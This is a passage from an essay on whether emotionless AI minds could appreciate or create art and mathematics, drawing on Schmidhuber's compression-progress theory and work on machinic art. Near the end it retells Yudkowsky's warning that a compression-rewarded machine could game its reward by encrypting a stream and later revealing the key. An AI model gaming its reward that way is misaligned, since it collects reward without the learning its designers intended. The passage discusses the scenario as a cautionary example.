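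Huh and colleagues compared two models by checking which items each one treats as most alike. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a cello closest to photographs of a violin, a double bass and a guitar, while a language model places the cello's caption closest to the captions for the violin, the guitar and an opera house. The models share two of three neighbours, so they score 0.67. In the real comparison, more capable language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong or weak agreement. With ten neighbours among about a thousand items, chance would give roughly 0.01, so the models had something in common even though most of their neighbours differed.

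Later tests have given mixed results. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one model's internal representations of texts into another's without any matched examples, which would have been impossible if the models had organised the texts in unrelated ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures exaggerate the similarity of large networks. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to place the same items near each other.

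This is weaker support for Minsky than it may seem, because these models all learned from material that humans produced. They may resemble one another because they learned about the same world or because they were trained on many of the same websites. *The Grounding Gap* also found that models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. A map of similarities doesn't show what anything is worth, so two systems could place the Schubert quintet next to the same ten pieces even if only one of them cared which it heard.

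### Proofs that need no shared taste

Two results from 2026 show how much mathematics humans can share with a very different kind of reasoner. One is a counterexample, found by an AI, to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point in a space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches the area around each point. The conjecture said that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule will undo the first. For example, the rule that moves (x, y) to (x + y², y) in the plane has a determinant of 1 everywhere, so it doesn't change areas, and the rule that moves (u, v) to (u − v², v) puts every point back where it was.

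Mathematicians used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Readers can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant, then putting two different points into the rule and seeing that both give the same result, so no second rule could undo it. Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify.

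The other result, proved by an AI system from OpenAI, is that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. On an ordinary cube, an ant can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners but only 2*n* flat sides, and *n* steps are always enough. The conjecture was that something similar holds for every such shape, so that the number of steps needed never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The proof passed a check by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

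Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, doesn't assess their beauty. If it verifies an AI system's proof, a person who finds the proof ugly still has to accept it. Kant pointed out that praise can't compel anyone to like a poem in the same way. People still have to confirm that the statement they give Lean is the conjecture they meant, which is a small problem of translation. But once they agree on the statement, they don't need to know how the AI system regards it.

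Finding a proof might require emotion even if checking one does not. In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that mathematical discovery depends on a sense of beauty. He thought that the unconscious mind produces far more combinations of ideas than anyone could examine, and that a feeling for elegance lets through the few worth considering. Damasio's bodily markers are supposed to narrow everyday choices in much the same way. If Poincaré was right about all mathematicians and not just human ones, an intelligence without emotions could check proofs but would seldom discover any.

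Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample, so the search that found it must have had some way to pick out promising candidates. The example doesn't cleanly refute Poincaré, because humans worked with the model and the model may have functional emotions. But a learned estimate of which candidates are worth pursuing could guide a search as Poincaré thought a sense of beauty did, and it wouldn't need to feel pleasant to do so.

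### Beautiful proofs and illuminating ones

Human mathematicians seem to enjoy mathematics much as other people enjoy art. Zeki, Romaya and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates*, had 15 mathematicians rate 60 formulas from −5 for ugly to +5 for beautiful, then scanned their brains as they viewed them again. The more beautiful they found a formula, the more activity there was in part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Earlier experiments had linked the same area to beauty in music and paintings. A philosophical Vulcan that understood all 60 formulas would presumably lack this response.

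How far mathematicians agree about beauty depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2016), mathematicians who judged the same short proof disagreed widely about its qualities, including its beauty. In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2024), British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British students largely agreed when shown pairs of mathematical objects and asked which was more beautiful. Pairwise choices avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. But researchers combine the choices into one ranking for a whole group, which hides individual differences, as average ratings of paintings do.

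Mathematicians also call some proofs illuminating, meaning that they show why a result is true as well as that it is. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof uses algebra. If the rule holds for *n*, adding the next odd number gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)², so the rule also holds for *n* + 1. Another proof uses squares of dots. Adding an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots along two sides of an *n* × *n* square makes the next square. Both proofs rest on the same equation, but many people feel that only the second shows them where the odd numbers come from.

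Mejía-Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare how well several proofs of one proposition explained it. Agreement was extremely high, but it was agreement about a pooled ranking among people with similar training, so it doesn't show that an alien would rank the proofs the same way. A being that couldn't see might get nothing from a proof drawn with dots and prefer an algebraic one.

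It is easier to test whether a mind has gained insight from a proof than whether it finds the proof beautiful. Someone who has understood the picture of dots should be able to guess what happens with cubes. Covering three faces of an *n* × *n* × *n* cube to make the next larger cube takes 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 small blocks, so the layers 1, 7 and 19 add up to 3³. A mathematician could set the Vulcan this problem without mentioning layers and see whether it extended the idea by itself. If it did, she would have good evidence that it had understood what the picture shows. She might still wish that it liked the picture, but she could keep working with it even if it didn't.

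## Could humans understand the art of a mind without emotions?

After the concert, the companion might offer to play the woman something of its own. She would then be the one listening to a work made for reasons she may not share. This assumes that a mind without emotions can make something worth calling art. Philosophers define art in many ways, so this section uses a loose test: art includes things that a mind makes or attends to for their own sake.

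A picture a language model produces because a user asked for it probably fails this test, as does a portrait a painter makes only for the money. A philosophical Vulcan could pass, because it can judge an activity worthwhile and take it up for that reason alone, but we can't infer from this what it would make. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers the clearest proposal about what such a mind might find interesting.

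### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a machine that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to record it. Any regularity helps. Once the machine knows the law of gravity, it no longer has to store the position of a falling apple at every moment, because it can work out most of the positions from the law. Whenever the machine learns to shorten its record, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

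reward = C(old) − C(new)

C(old) is the length of the record when compressed with the machine's old method, and C(new) is its length when compressed with the new one. Both include the length of the method itself, so the machine can't lower the total just by moving data from the record into the method.

Both methods must also encode the same record. Suppose everything the machine has heard takes up 900 bits, and a new piece of music brings the total to 1,000. The machine then finds a pattern that lets it store all of it in 800 bits. The reward is 1,000 − 800 = 200. The new piece added only 100 bits, so at least half of the saving must come from older music that turned out to follow the same pattern. Schmidhuber thinks good art often works by revealing such connections between things the observer already knew.

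If the machine plays the piece again and learns nothing more, the reward is 800 − 800 = 0. Random noise gives no reward either, because no method can shorten it. Noise has high surprisal, so a machine rewarded only for surprisal might watch a screen of static forever. Schmidhuber's machine would stop watching the static, and it would also leave a dark room once it had learned that nothing there changes. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a machine among red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise, so the machine only has to learn to open the next red box.

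The theory also gives a plausible account of how people choose songs. They avoid songs they have just heard ten times in a row and songs whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to them. They prefer something in between, depending on what they already know. This would explain why people who have studied Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which has no home key, tend to like it more than others do. Schmidhuber's evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. He proposed testing whether people feel the most reward when their predictions are improving fastest. Cheung's experiments with pop chords didn't test this, because they measured how surprising each chord was rather than how much listeners learned from it.

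### Curiosity or beauty?

Schmidhuber distinguishes curiosity from beauty. A person can be curious about a railway timetable without finding it beautiful, and can find a familiar face beautiful without learning anything from it. Schmidhuber says that, among comparable things, an observer finds the one with the shortest description the most beautiful. A face takes few bits to store if it is symmetrical or close to the average of the faces the observer has seen. Interest is the rate at which a description is getting shorter, so a thing can stay beautiful after it has stopped being interesting.

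This doesn't fit the woman well. On her fiftieth hearing, the Schubert may still be beautiful by Schmidhuber's definition, but she would get almost no reward for playing it again. He could answer that she still notices new details, or that she returns for another kind of reward. He deliberately sets aside cases such as a song that someone calls beautiful because it reminds them of their first kiss. That is a large omission for a theory of human music, and it probably excludes most of what "heartbreaking" refers to. A mind without emotions would have no emotional memories of this kind, so the theory may describe its art better than ours.

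The art of a mind without emotions might be hard to tell from science. Schmidhuber thinks artists and scientists both look for new regularities, but that scientists state exactly what they have found. Someone looking at a painting may feel that she suddenly understands something without knowing which of her memories the painting has simplified. A machine that could inspect how it compresses its memories would be able to identify which ones had been simplified, and its art might come with something like research notes.

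Schmidhuber also calls the reward "fun" and "internal joy", but these names don't establish that the machine feels pleasure. If it did enjoy saving 200 bits, it would have affect, and would resemble the companion that has pleasure but no emotions. In the simple versions that researchers have built since 1990, the reward is a number that a learning program uses to choose its next action. That might make the reward a functional emotion, but it doesn't show that the program feels anything. The machine would open the same boxes whether or not it enjoyed them, so a person could study its choices without knowing whether it did. She would need to know this only if understanding a work requires sharing in its maker's experience.

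### Empathy with the maker

Penha and Carvalhais (2018) argue in *Will Machinic Art Lay Beyond Our Ability to Understand It?* that humans will not be able to understand machinic art. On their view, people understand a work by working out what its maker chose and why. John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4* uses radios, and judging it by whatever happens to be on air would be silly, because Cage chose the procedure and not the programmes. To guess at a maker's reasons, people imagine themselves in the maker's place, drawing on their own experience of having a body, growing up among other people and knowing that they will die.

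In 2016, two students left a pair of glasses on the floor of the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, and visitors admired and photographed them. Penha and Carvalhais see this as evidence of how hard people will search for an intention behind anything that might be art, though many people took it as proof that modern art is meaningless.

They then consider a future machine that is conscious and makes art because it wants to. They think its experience would be so unlike ours that we couldn't put ourselves in its place, much as Rescher argued that we might not understand alien science. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, and they say the same of a lion's art. We might well find a meaning in the machine's work, but it would be the meaning a human would have intended.

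Penha and Carvalhais's best example is a small Japanese pufferfish. The male builds a large circular pattern in the seabed sand and decorates it with shells, and David Attenborough has called the fish nature's greatest artist. But the male builds the circle to attract a female and ignores it afterwards. Even the scientists who studied the fish thought it strange that males never reuse their nests. Penha and Carvalhais suspect this seems strange only because we expect an artist to value the work itself.

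Penha and Carvalhais assume only that their machine is conscious and at least as intelligent as a human, so it might have feelings. They require an artist to have a point of view, so a machine with no experience at all could not make art in their sense. Nagel denied that we can reach a bat's experience by subtracting parts of our own, and we may be equally unable to imagine a philosophical Vulcan's experience by leaving out our feelings.

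### What people can learn without empathy

The pufferfish also counts against their conclusion. People misread the circles, but biologists found out what they were for by watching the fish, without knowing what it is like to be one. A machine of Schmidhuber's kind would be easier to study because researchers could look through its records. If it kept returning to one piece, they could find out which pattern had earned the reward and what the machine had already learned. They would then have the machine's own reason for its choice rather than a human reason projected onto it.

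They might also be able to predict what it would do next. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) redefines interest as the progress a machine can still expect to make. The paper proves that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, under either of two common assumptions about the data the machine will encounter. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Under a third assumption, which favours data that a computer can generate quickly, there is almost no chance of further progress. If either of the first two assumptions is roughly right, a person with access to the machine's records could often guess which works it would go back to, even if all of those works bored her.

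People also enjoy patterns that nobody made, such as sunsets or the seashells Kant admired. Penha and Carvalhais accept this, but say that we call something art only if we think somebody intended it as art. By their standard, a woman who liked the companion's piece the way she likes a shell would not have understood it as art.

She might still do more than admire its surface. If she heard the pattern that had earned the companion its reward, and enjoyed discovering it, that would be appreciation, even if the companion had felt no pleasure of its own. But the pattern would have to be new to her and something she could learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that what helps a machine learn need not help a human, because the two know different things and learn in different ways. They think all general intelligences might eventually agree on what is interesting, but they don't assume it.

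She wouldn't be able to hear some patterns even after the companion had explained them. The digits of π look random, and simple statistical methods can't predict the next one, but a very short program can produce them all. If the companion turned the digits into a melody and told her the rule, she could check every note, but the melody would probably still sound random to her.

She might also understand why the companion liked something and not care. In a talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky recalls telling Schmidhuber that science isn't the best way to earn rewards for compression. A machine could earn more by building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key. The key might show that a million random-looking digits were all 1s before encryption, and the machine would collect an enormous reward. A defender of the theory could reply that a good learner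 would come to expect the key, so whether the trick kept working would depend on how the machine measured its progress. Yudkowsky was warning against giving a powerful AI this goal, but his device is also a good example of unfamiliar art. Anyone can understand how it works and why it earns the machine a reward, but hardly anyone would want to watch it again.

### Art made to please people

People may rarely encounter such art, because developers design today's systems to suit human taste. In *Made by and for humans?*, Arielli (2024) calls the problem of fitting AI to human taste "aesthetic alignment." One of his examples is a Google program that learned to score pictures from human ratings, including amateur photographers' ratings of more than 255,000 images.

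Arielli worries that relying on average ratings leads to kitsch. Most people prefer a sunset to a rubbish bin, so a system that follows the average will favour sunsets, but interesting art often defies most people's expectations. Image generators tend to start from idyllic landscapes and rich colours, and a user who wants something else has to steer them away. A system could learn one person's taste instead, but it might then show her only more of what she already likes.

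Arielli also imagines machines with aesthetic preferences of their own, which might make works too complex for any human to follow. Their music might be unbearable to most listeners. Developers could simplify it, as a chess program can play below its full strength against a human. Listeners could also learn to like some of it, as they have with Schoenberg. Arielli suggests that chess players who train with computers could adopt a more computer-like style, and human taste might move towards the machine's in the same way.

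For now, a system's pictures reveal very little about what it would make for itself. If one of them moves the woman, the most likely explanation is that the system learned from pictures that had moved other people. Training on human ratings would probably have suppressed any tendency to make things that only a machine could find interesting. We would need such works to test Penha and Carvalhais's argument, so people's success in understanding today's AI pictures is poor evidence against it. Asking a language model to make art for other machines wouldn't help much either, because it has been trained on a great deal of human writing about robots and would probably produce what people expect machine art to look like.

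Some AI researchers want to rely less on human taste, for reasons unrelated to art. One existing method uses a language model's predictions of what humans would find interesting to choose tasks for another AI system to learn from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this will work in areas people haven't explored. An earlier version of their paper, *Position* (2026), calls for systems that judge for themselves where they could still gain insight, without humans filtering the material.

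Such a system might invent puzzles because it expected to learn from them. If it had no further use for what it learned, the puzzles would meet the loose test for art about as well as a musical canon a composer writes for the pleasure of working it out. Nobody would have chosen the puzzles to please an audience, and the first people to see them might be engineers checking the training data for errors.
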